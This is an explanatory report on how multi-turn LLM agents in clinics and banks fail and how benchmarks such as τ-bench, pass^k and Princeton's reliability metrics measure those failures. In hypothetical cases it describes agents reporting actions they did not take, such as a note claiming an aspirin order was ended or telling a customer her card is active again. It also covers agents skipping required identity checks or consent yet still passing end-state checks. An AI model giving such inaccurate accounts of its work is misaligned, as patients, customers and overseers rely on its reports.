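# Reliability of multi-turn LLM agents in healthcare and finance: how they fail and how the failures are measured

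## What a multi-turn agent does in a clinic or a bank

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces the text likely to follow. On its own, it can answer a question about blood thinners, but it needs software tools to look up a patient's kidney test or block a bank card. An agent is an LLM that works in a loop, reading messages and results, calling such tools and deciding its next step, until it gives a final reply or reaches a limit. Hospitals and banks now use agents to take calls, search records and prepare or carry out transactions, so a mistake can lead to a wrong prescription or a wrong payment.

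### The parts of an agent

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and limits. To make a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance for a patient's latest laboratory results. The harness passes the request to the hospital's software and adds the answer to the text the model reads next. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a test built at Stanford on altered copies of real patient records, gave models 14 tools. Some search laboratory results, notes and medication orders, and others create prescriptions, referrals, appointments and messages to patients.

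Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A hospital that connects a well-tested model to its own record system therefore has, in effect, a new and untested agent.

A turn is one user message and the agent's reply, which may involve no tool calls or several dozen. A session is one continuous run of the agent, including all its turns and tool calls. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can take into account at once. When a session outgrows it, the harness has to cut or condense the earlier part.

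### A lost card

A hypothetical customer, Dana, tells her bank's agent that she has lost her credit card. The agent must first verify that she is Dana. Otherwise, anyone who knows Dana's name could interfere with her account. The agent then looks up her cards, finds two, and has to ask which one is missing.

Suppose this bank's rule is that staff must freeze a lost card, which they can undo, unless the customer sees a charge she does not recognise. In that case they must cancel it, which permanently retires the number. The agent lists the recent charges, and Dana does not recognise one for $43 at a pharmacy. So the agent cancels the card, orders a replacement and disputes the charge. So far, the agent could have gone wrong by picking the wrong card, freezing it when the rule requires cancelling, or sending the replacement to an old address.

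Ten minutes later Dana writes again to say that she found the card in her coat and that the pharmacy charge was hers. Some of the agent's earlier information is now wrong, so it should withdraw the dispute, explain that the old card number will not work again, and leave the replacement order alone. A poor agent might tell her that the card is active again when nothing in the bank's system has changed. In a similar example from Anthropic, an agent can end a conversation by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

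### A referral and a prescription

In the second invented case, a doctor asks the clinic's agent to refer Mr. Okafor, who is 82, to a cardiologist for an irregular heartbeat (atrial fibrillation) and to start him on apixaban, a blood thinner.

The dose depends on facts the doctor has not mentioned. Under the drug's US label, doctors halve the usual dose for a patient with this condition who meets two of three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Mr. Okafor's creatinine is normal. His record lists two weights, 64 kg from last year and 58 kg from last week. An agent that uses the older weight will order twice the correct dose, and the order will look ordinary.

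The medication list also shows daily aspirin, which adds to the risk of bleeding, so a good agent asks the doctor about it. She replies that Mr. Okafor should stop the aspirin. The agent now has to write a note and make three changes in the record: create the referral, create the prescription and end the aspirin order. The hardest failure to spot is a note that lists all three changes when the agent made only two. If the agent didn't end the aspirin order, the doctor may believe from the note that it did, while Mr. Okafor goes on taking both drugs.

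### What makes these settings different

An agent that books restaurants can make the same kinds of mistake, but in a bank or a clinic, binding rules govern how the agent does a task as well as the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between completing a task, completing it within policy, and stopping safely. An agent that did everything correctly except check Dana's identity has completed the task but broken the rules. One that handed her to a member of staff (an escalation) has stopped safely without completing the task.

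Many of the actions are also hard or impossible to undo. Software engineers often deal with a failed program by returning it to an earlier saved state. Restoring an agent this way doesn't reverse its effects on the outside world, such as a tablet the patient has already taken. Wang and colleagues note that a restored agent may also issue the same payment a second time. They examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35.

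A bank also has to be able to show afterwards who did what and on what grounds, and in a clinic the next doctor will treat whatever the agent wrote in the record as fact. Finally, the institution answers for the result to the patient or customer and to its regulators. Cao (2026) argues in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that a bank has to consider not only an agent's capabilities but also the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene.

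### Where agents were at work in late 2026

Much of the work that hospitals and banks have described giving to agents is answering questions, looking up information and preparing material. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, though this doesn't show whether callers got the right help. More than 18,000 Bank of America service staff use a tool that summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps, as *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in July. BMO, a Canadian bank, has given its employees an agent for credit card problems similar to Dana's, according to *BMO Turns to Agentic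 AI to Resolve Card Issues* (PYMNTS, 2026). *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how BNY and DBS use agents in the back office, for example on transfers that have not settled, but limit what the agents can do on their own.

Institutions are warier of their customers' agents. Large US banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026). In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, says health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

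Such accounts call for some caution because the industry has no clear definition of an agent, as Alexander and Xiao (2026) point out in *An agentic bank?*. The term can cover both a tool that only suggests next steps to staff and one that cancels cards. Research on healthcare agents leans towards the more limited kind. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025. Answering medical questions was common, but about 59% of the studies had not implemented treatment planning or prescribing.

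### What an exam question measures

For years developers tested medical models mainly with single-turn tests, which grade one response to one prompt. MedQA, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing examinations. Such tests are cheap and easy to mark, and they measure whether a model has the medical knowledge an agent needs and can apply it to a described patient.

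An exam question about Mr. Okafor would give his age, current weight and creatinine, and ask for the dose. A model that has learned the label's rule would get it right. In the clinic, the same model has to find the weight, notice that there are two, pick the recent one, spot the aspirin, ask about it, and then create the orders. On the exam, the question writer has already done most of this work. The exam also has no second turn, so it can't test what happens when the user changes the facts midway, as Dana did.

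Giving a model tools does not fully close this gap. Liu and colleagues observe that MedAgentBench, an earlier test in a simulated record system, consists mostly of single steps such as retrieving one laboratory value or placing one order. Their own tasks average 27 tool calls. In May 2026 the best of the 12 models they tested, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of the tasks in a single attempt, and its failures were spread across retrieval, reasoning and action.

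### Accuracy and reliability

A figure like 46% measures accuracy, which is how often the agent is right. Reliability covers how consistently it is right and how bad its failures are, so two agents with the same accuracy can be very different to work with.

Suppose two bank agents each handle ten types of request and succeed in 90% of attempts. The first fails every request about joint accounts and no others. The second fails one in ten requests of every type, with no visible pattern. The bank can send joint-account requests to its staff and leave the rest to the first agent, but it can't tell which requests to keep from the second.

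Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They run each task several times and score the agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first bank agent would score 1 on every task and the second about 0.64. (A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.) The researchers also measure how well an agent copes with rephrased requests and faulty tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how severe its rule violations are.

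Severity is reported separately from the overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common among agents for most failures to do little harm and a few to do a great deal.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the latest, and found only small gains in overall reliability, although accuracy had risen a good deal. Newer models broke fewer rules and better judged their chances of success, but they were hardly more consistent from one run to the next. In simulated customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The study covers two benchmarks with one harness for each, and the customer service part has only 26 tasks,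 so the gap between gains in accuracy and reliability could well differ in a real bank. Their practical point holds whatever the size of that gap: an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to an employee who checks its work, but unacceptable where nobody does.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks make the problem worse. As a first estimate, if an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. At 98% per step, the chance of completing 27 steps without an error is 0.98²⁷, or about 58%.

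| Accuracy per step | Chance of 27 correct steps | Steps at which the chance falls to about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 14 |
| 98% | 58% | 34 |
| 99% | 76% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

The last column solves the same formula for the number of steps, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue, more hopefully, that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly increases the length of the tasks a model can complete. Going from 98% to 99% doubles that length, even though the gain looks minor on a single-step test.

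The calculation rests on two assumptions, which the same paper states and then shows to be false for real models. One is that errors are never repaired. In practice, the agent can try again if a tool returns an error message or a customer objects. An agent with 98% accuracy per step that caught and fixed half its errors would do as well as one with 99%, finishing 76% of the 27-step tasks.

How often agents do this is less clear. In 72% of the failed runs Wang and colleagues studied, the run contained information that contradicted the error before the failure, like last week's weight in Mr. Okafor's record. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The study includes only failed runs, so it leaves out successful repairs. A language model annotated the runs, and most of them were web research and similar tasks without patients or bank customers.

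The other assumption is that steps are independent and equally accurate. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of a long run to 0.44 in the last, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. So errors cluster, and with the same average accuracy per step, the bank could see fewer bad sessions but much worse ones. At 98% accuracy, 27 steps produce an average of 0.54 errors per session. If all the errors fell in one session out of ten, that session would contain five or six, and 90% of sessions would be flawless, compared with 58% if errors were independent.

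Measured success rates can be lower or higher than the formula predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% for tasks about four times as long, but it solved only 22.2% of those. *Beyond pass@1* attributes such shortfalls to errors that persist once made. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because concentrating the same number of errors in fewer runs would leave more runs flawless. The individual steps in the longer tasks were probably harder too. Another model in the study, GLM-4.5 Air, stopped before finishing the first part of the task in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Averaged over all ten models, however, success levelled off, at 50.5% for long tasks and 52.1% for very long ones, whereas a constant error rate would have kept lowering it.

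*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats the assumption that errors compound independently from step to step as a useful baseline, not a law. It finds instead that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the bad runs.

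## Measuring success over repeated attempts

An agent can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so a single run is weak evidence of reliability. Researchers need to run each task many times, which is affordable only if no person has to play the customer or mark the result. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a language model plays the customer and a program checks what the agent did.

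### How τ-bench scores a conversation

The test simulates two businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each has a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a written policy for the agent to follow.

In one of the shop tasks, the simulated user is a customer called Mei Davis. Her instructions, which the agent can't see, are to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt and sad, and she keeps her messages very short. The shop's policy allows one return or exchange per order, so the agent has to work out both savings, tell her the amounts, and return the bottle, which saves her more.

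Mei may word her request differently in each run, and the agent may look things up in any order. When the conversation ends, a program runs an end-state check, which compares the shop's database with the single correct version. The agent passes if the two are identical and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. There is no partial credit, so an agent that returned the bottle but mentioned only one amount would fail.

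The check works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running every shop task at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examining the ones it rarely solved.

An agent can still pass while breaking the rules. If it issued the return without Mei's explicit agreement, which the policy requires, the database would look the same. An agent that cancelled Dana's bank card before checking her identity would pass for the same reason.

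A pass also doesn't show that the agent used the policy. Removing the policy from GPT-4o's instructions only lowered its success rate on the retail tasks from 61% to 57%, so common sense was enough for most of the tasks it could solve. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are harder to guess, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. A bank's rules on disputes and identity checks are probably more like the airline's.

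Of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested for their 2024 paper, GPT-4o did best, solving 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. They read 36 of its failed shop conversations. In 55% of these, GPT-4o put a wrong detail into a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, and in 19% it handled only part of the request.

The test design is still in use, though those scores are dated. Sierra, the company behind the test, says on its *𝜏-Bench leaderboard* that Anthropic, OpenAI and others cite the test when they release models. Sierra has since published an upgraded version, τ²-bench. A later test in the family, τ-Banking, is set in a bank.

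### Three ways to count successes

Developers usually publish pass@1, the average share of tasks an agent solves in a single attempt. If an agent attempts the same task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do.

Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers first used it for programming, where a model can write ten versions of a program and automatic tests can pick out one that works. A customer service agent can't make ten attempts and keep the best one, because each attempt can affect the customer, for example by cancelling their bank card. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k for customer service, which measures the chance that all k attempts succeed.

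To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They then average over all tasks. Suppose an agent solves a task in four of five runs, and k is 2. Five runs form ten pairs, and in six of those pairs both runs succeeded, so the estimate is 0.6. Simply squaring the 80% success rate would give 0.64, and estimates made that way come out slightly too high on average. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Here it gives 1, because no pair contains two failures.

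Which of two agents scores higher can depend on the measure. For example, an erratic agent might solve each task on 70% of attempts, while a predictable agent solves the same seven out of ten tasks every time and always fails the other three.

| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 70% | 99% | 24% |
| Predictable agent | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The erratic agent's pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or 24%, while its pass@4 is about 99%, because four attempts almost always include a success. But a bank could more easily deploy the predictable agent and send the three tasks it can't do to staff, as with the joint-account requests. This assumes that the bank can recognise those tasks when a customer asks for them, which is easier if they all concern joint accounts than if they turn out to involve two conflicting rules.

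Pass^4 measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all four attempts at the same task, not the chance that it serves four customers in a row without a mistake. If four customers arrive with requests drawn at random from the list, both agents have a 24% chance of handling all four correctly. The predictable agent makes just as many mistakes as the other, but the bank can predict which requests it will get wrong.

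GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If it had solved every task with the same 61% probability, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only some of the time.

These repeated runs all use the same instructions and working tools. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) extends pass^k by also rewording the requests and making tools fail, for instance by timing out or returning incomplete replies. It reports success as a function of the number of attempts, the amount of rewording and the rate of tool failures. A reworded request counts as solved if it leads to the same end state. The paper tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models.

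### Twelve measures of reliability

A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it is bad at the tasks. To measure reliability separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues developed twelve metrics from four concerns that recur when engineers assess systems in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
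|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Does the same task end the same way each time? |
| | Actions used | Does the agent use the same mix of tools? |
| | Order of actions | Does it use them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Do cost and time stay stable? |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy is left when tools fail? |
| | Environment | How much is left when data formats or field names change? |
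| | Wording | How much is left when users rephrase requests? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Does stated confidence match the success rate? |
| | Discrimination | Is confidence higher for successes than for failures? |
| | Brier score | How far is stated confidence from the actual results? |
| Safety | Compliance | What share of conversations break no rule? |
| | Harm | How mild are the violations that do occur? |

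*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that agents which act on outside systems also need to be tested on whether they can recover from a failure and whether people can keep control of them. Both seem at least as important as the cost per run for agents that handle prescriptions or payments.

**Consistency.** Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is again the share of runs that succeed. The formula divides the variance of the results, p(1 − p), by its maximum, 0.25, and subtracts the ratio from 1. The erratic agent scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)² = 0.16. The predictable agent scores 1, because it also scores 1 on the three tasks it always fails.

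Published scores depend on the number of runs, because an erratic agent will sometimes succeed every time by luck when there are only a few. Over five runs, the 70% agent would score 0.33 on average, twice its true score. Older figures have a different problem, a faulty formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the project's current results, the formula in the first version of the paper gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. The 30% to 75% range first announced for outcome consistency comes from that formula.

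The order of actions matters more in a bank than it might elsewhere. An agent that checks a customer's identity after opening the account uses the same tools and leaves the same database as one that checks it before. The models Rabanser and colleagues tested were much better at repeating the mix of actions than their order.

**Predictability.** After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. To measure calibration, they sort the answers into groups of similar confidence. The calibration error is

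Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the group's success rate and average confidence. Suppose an agent is 90% confident in 20 cases and succeeds in 14, and is 60% confident in 10 cases and succeeds in 6. The gap is 20 points in the larger group and zero in the smaller one, so the error is about 13 points. The published score is 1 minus the error, here 0.87.

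Good calibration doesn't necessarily help the bank decide which cases to check. The erratic and predictable agents would both have a calibration error of zero if they said "70%" every time. A stricter measure is the Brier score, the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The researchers again subtract it from 1. Before that subtraction, saying "70%" every time gives a score of 0.21. The predictable agent could reduce this to zero by saying 100% for the tasks it can do and 0% for the others. The erratic agent could improve its score only by looking back over a finished run and noticing that something had gone wrong.

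**Safety.** An LLM judge (a language model that grades an agent's work against written criteria) reads each conversation and looks for violations of a list of rules. In the airline test, these cover matters such as identity checks, correct amounts and changes the customer didn't ask for. Each conversation with a violation gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, based on the worst one in it. The safety score is

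1 − (share of conversations with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because rare disasters barely change an average. If safety were included, an agent that scored 0.9 on the other three dimensions and caused a severe violation in one conversation out of ten would score 0.9 overall, compared with 0.925 if it caused no violations. They recommend treating safety as a separate condition that agents must meet. But the safety score is itself an average, and an agent that sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong person would still get 0.99, so a bank would also have to look at the individual violations.

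### What the Princeton experiment found

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the airline part of τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches, files and calculations. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of errors such as wrong answer keys, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. According to the paper, they ran every task five times with the original wording. They also ran versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, they changed data formats or made 20% of tool calls fail.

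Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steeply but reliability rose only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate in the airline test and close to nothing on GAIA. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on GAIA rose from 52.5% to 76.2%, while reliability rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The same model can also be much more reliable at one kind of work than another. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency in the airline test but only 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for that model.

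The airline test is closer to banking. The table compares a small early model with two recent ones, using the tracker's entries *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. In late November 2026 the tracker had no results for models released after May.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
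|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration score | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is chance) | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Conversations without a violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Safety score | 0.551 | 0.968 | 0.962 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency is almost as high as GPT-5.5's, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. The percentages fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks rather than five; 79.5%, for example, is 62 of 78 conversations. If each task was run three times, the number of tasks with mixed results fell only slightly, from seven for Claude 3 Haiku to six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5. The number solved in all three runs rose much more, from at most three to 12 or 13, and then to 18 or 19.

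The claim that reliability has barely improved holds only if reliability is measured separately from accuracy. The newer agents do far better on pass^3, and a bank would notice the difference. But the bank still couldn't predict the outcome for about five of 26 types of request.

Calibration improved a great deal, but part of the improvement may reflect higher accuracy. An agent that always said it was 90% confident would have a calibration score of 0.3 if it succeeded 20% of the time and 0.9 if it succeeded 80% of the time. Those figures are close to the real ones for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that they designed the metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise them, but this is only partly true of calibration. Discrimination is better evidence that an agent can tell its successful runs from its failed ones. It improved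 in the airline test, but on GAIA it stagnated and in some recent models got worse. A hospital that wanted to send an agent's least confident cases to a doctor would need good discrimination above all.

**Robustness** to faults was close to perfect for most models, possibly in large part because few faults reached the agents. According to the paper, the testing software retries each failed call up to three times before passing on an error, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten would then reach the agent, affecting about 2% of all calls. Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy in the airline test, where only a few actions are possible, but several lost a lot on GAIA, where a slight misreading can send the agent on a very different search.

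According to the tracker, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in about 50 of 78 conversations, and the newer GPT-5.5 did so in five. The average severity of violations fell only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6, although five conversations are too few to say much about severity.

Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation in every model, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions. The judge was GPT-4o, which is much older than most of the models it judged, and they acknowledge that relying on an LLM judge introduces its own reliability problems.

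### Whether accuracy will make these measures redundant

One argument against measuring reliability separately is that it will improve as agents become more accurate. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report 100% confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds when accuracy is perfect, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder tests as models improve. Until accuracy is nearly perfect, two agents with the same score can differ as much as the erratic agent and the predictable one.

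The objection has some force well before accuracy reaches 100%, at least for outcome consistency. At 80% accuracy, an agent's outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99% it can't be below 0.96, so the metric barely distinguishes erratic agents from consistent ones. The severity of failures is still worth measuring at that accuracy. A bank whose agent handles 10,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy still has 100 failures a day, and it needs to know whether those are unanswered questions or payments to the wrong account.

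In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy would be enough for agents that work alone where the stakes are high, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't believe their trend will continue in a straight line, although a straight line would bring agents to full reliability within three years. They say that only time can test this expectation.

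Tests of this size are too small to confirm such accuracy anyway. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a bank would need about 3,000 independent test conversations with no failures. An agent that passed 78 out of 78 conversations could still have a failure rate of almost 4%.

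## Errors when information arrives piece by piece

Patients and customers usually mention facts over several messages, often without knowing which ones matter. An agent that answers after the first message has to guess the rest, and if it then treats its guess as settled, it may not revise it when later facts arrive.

Suppose Mrs. Lind writes to her clinic's agent that her knee hurts and asks what she can take. The agent suggests ibuprofen. In her second message, she says the pain is worst at night, so the agent moves the dose to the evening. In her third, she mentions a sensitive stomach, and the agent adds a drug to protect it. In her fourth, she says for the first time that she takes apixaban, a blood thinner. Taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding, so the agent should withdraw its suggestion. A poor agent keeps its plan and tells her to take the ibuprofen and apixaban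 a few hours apart, which doesn't remove the danger.

The same model might well have warned against ibuprofen if she had put everything in one message. It could also have asked at the start which medicines she takes.

### Cutting instructions into shards

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse models perform when the same information arrives gradually in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split test tasks with complete instructions into "shards", short messages that each add one piece of information. One arithmetic problem asks how much profit Josh made on a house after buying it for $80,000 and spending $50,000 on repairs that raised its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks only about Josh's profit, then gives the price, the repair costs and the rise in value in separate messages.

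A language model did the cutting and rewording, and the researchers checked every result by hand. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one shard per turn and picked the one that best fitted the tested model's last reply, so a model that asked about repair costs would normally get them. The researchers did not tell the models under test that the first message would be incomplete.

Rewording alone could lower the scores, so the researchers also ran a control that listed all the shards in a single message. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance in this control. Most of any further loss must therefore come from spreading the information over several turns.

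The experiment covered 15 models, among them GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The six tasks were writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. On average, models performed 39% worse with the sharded instruction than with the complete one. Strong models lost as much as weak ones, with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B both dropping about 38%. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a complex instruction into just two messages caused a large drop in performance.

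The scoring was as lenient as pass@k because each conversation got the score of its best answer. A banking agent that sent money to the wrong account in the second turn and the right one in the fifth would pass.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times in each form, calculated two figures from the ten scores, and averaged each figure over all tasks. Aptitude is the 90th percentile score, roughly what the model achieves in its best runs. Unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between good runs and bad ones.

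When the models received instructions in pieces (sharded) rather than all at once, their aptitude fell by 16% and their unreliability rose by 112%. With sharded instructions, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. The researchers conclude that the models can mostly still do the tasks, but far less dependably.

The percentiles make this contrast look sharper than it is. Four of the six kinds of task are scored 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If a model solves such a task in two to eight of its ten runs, its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. A model that went from ten successes to two would therefore show no loss of aptitude. A small loss of aptitude means only that the model still succeeds sometimes, and a patient who asks once may get a wrong answer.

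Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word, doesn't solve the problem. With GPT-4o's temperature at zero, its unreliability was only about 3 points on complete instructions but still about 30 on sharded ones, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. A slight difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### The effect of an early answer

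In the code and arithmetic tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and the stopping rule may inflate it. A conversation ends once the model answers correctly, so a correct first answer could count as late simply because nothing followed it.

The models' answers grew longer with each attempt, which is another sign that they build on their mistakes instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions. Models also gave less weight to facts from the middle of a conversation. When they summarised documents that arrived over eight turns, 20% of their citations went to the last batch and only 8% each to the second and third.

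Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier answers affect its final one. They took finished conversations, replaced all the model's replies except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model answer the final message again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required tool calls but fell by 13 points on code, probably because the earlier drafts of the code contained useful work.

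With the model's earlier replies removed, 303 of 595 failures on pass-or-fail tasks became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would have changed in a plain rerun too. Li and colleagues checked this on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B. Removing the replies beat a plain rerun by 36 points, but the researchers had picked conversations that had gone badly, so the usual benefit is probably smaller. A model's earlier replies do cause part of the loss, but deleting them all would be a crude remedy.

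### Results for newer models

Li and colleagues also repeated the original comparison on 627 tasks with a newer set of models, keeping GPT-4o for reference.

| Model | Points lost when information arrives gradually |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

The best newer models lose less than GPT-4o, but still a good deal. Luna's loss of 13.7 points is not directly comparable with the 39% from 2025, which is a relative loss. The test conditions also differ: GPT-4o itself lost about 28 points in the original experiment.

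Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models a way to search documents, as a bank might for an agent that has to look up its policies. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude dropped by only 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the top scorer, lost 5.4 points, and Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

Part of the drop in scores occurred before the model had read anything, because the search worked less well with reworded clues. With a simple keyword search, scores fell 11.7 points even when all the clues were in one message. Search explains only part of the drop, because the gradual version still scored 11.6 points lower when the search found every passage the model needed for both versions of a question.

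Scores that fall during a conversation don't always reflect this kind of loss. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second follow-up, but the follow-ups may have been harder. *ToolTurns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The paper cautions that the LLM judge did not see the results of earlier tool calls and may have marked down answers that correctly reused them.

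### Whether the model misreads the user

Laban and colleagues treat the loss as a weakness of the models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a misunderstanding between user and model. In their view, an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since users dislike an assistant that keeps refusing or asking questions. The guess suits an average user and fails when this particular user means something else. They split the chance of a given reply into two parts:

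P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor reflects how well the model does a clearly stated task, and the second how well it works out what the task is. They argue that conversation damages only the second, and that neither larger models nor better training can repair it, because users leave out information the model would need.

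The proposed remedy is a mediator, a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the first model to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing a few failed conversations with the complete instructions. The table gives average scores on code, databases, tool calls and arithmetic.

| Model | Complete instruction | Piece by piece | With mediator |
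|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2 with complete instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

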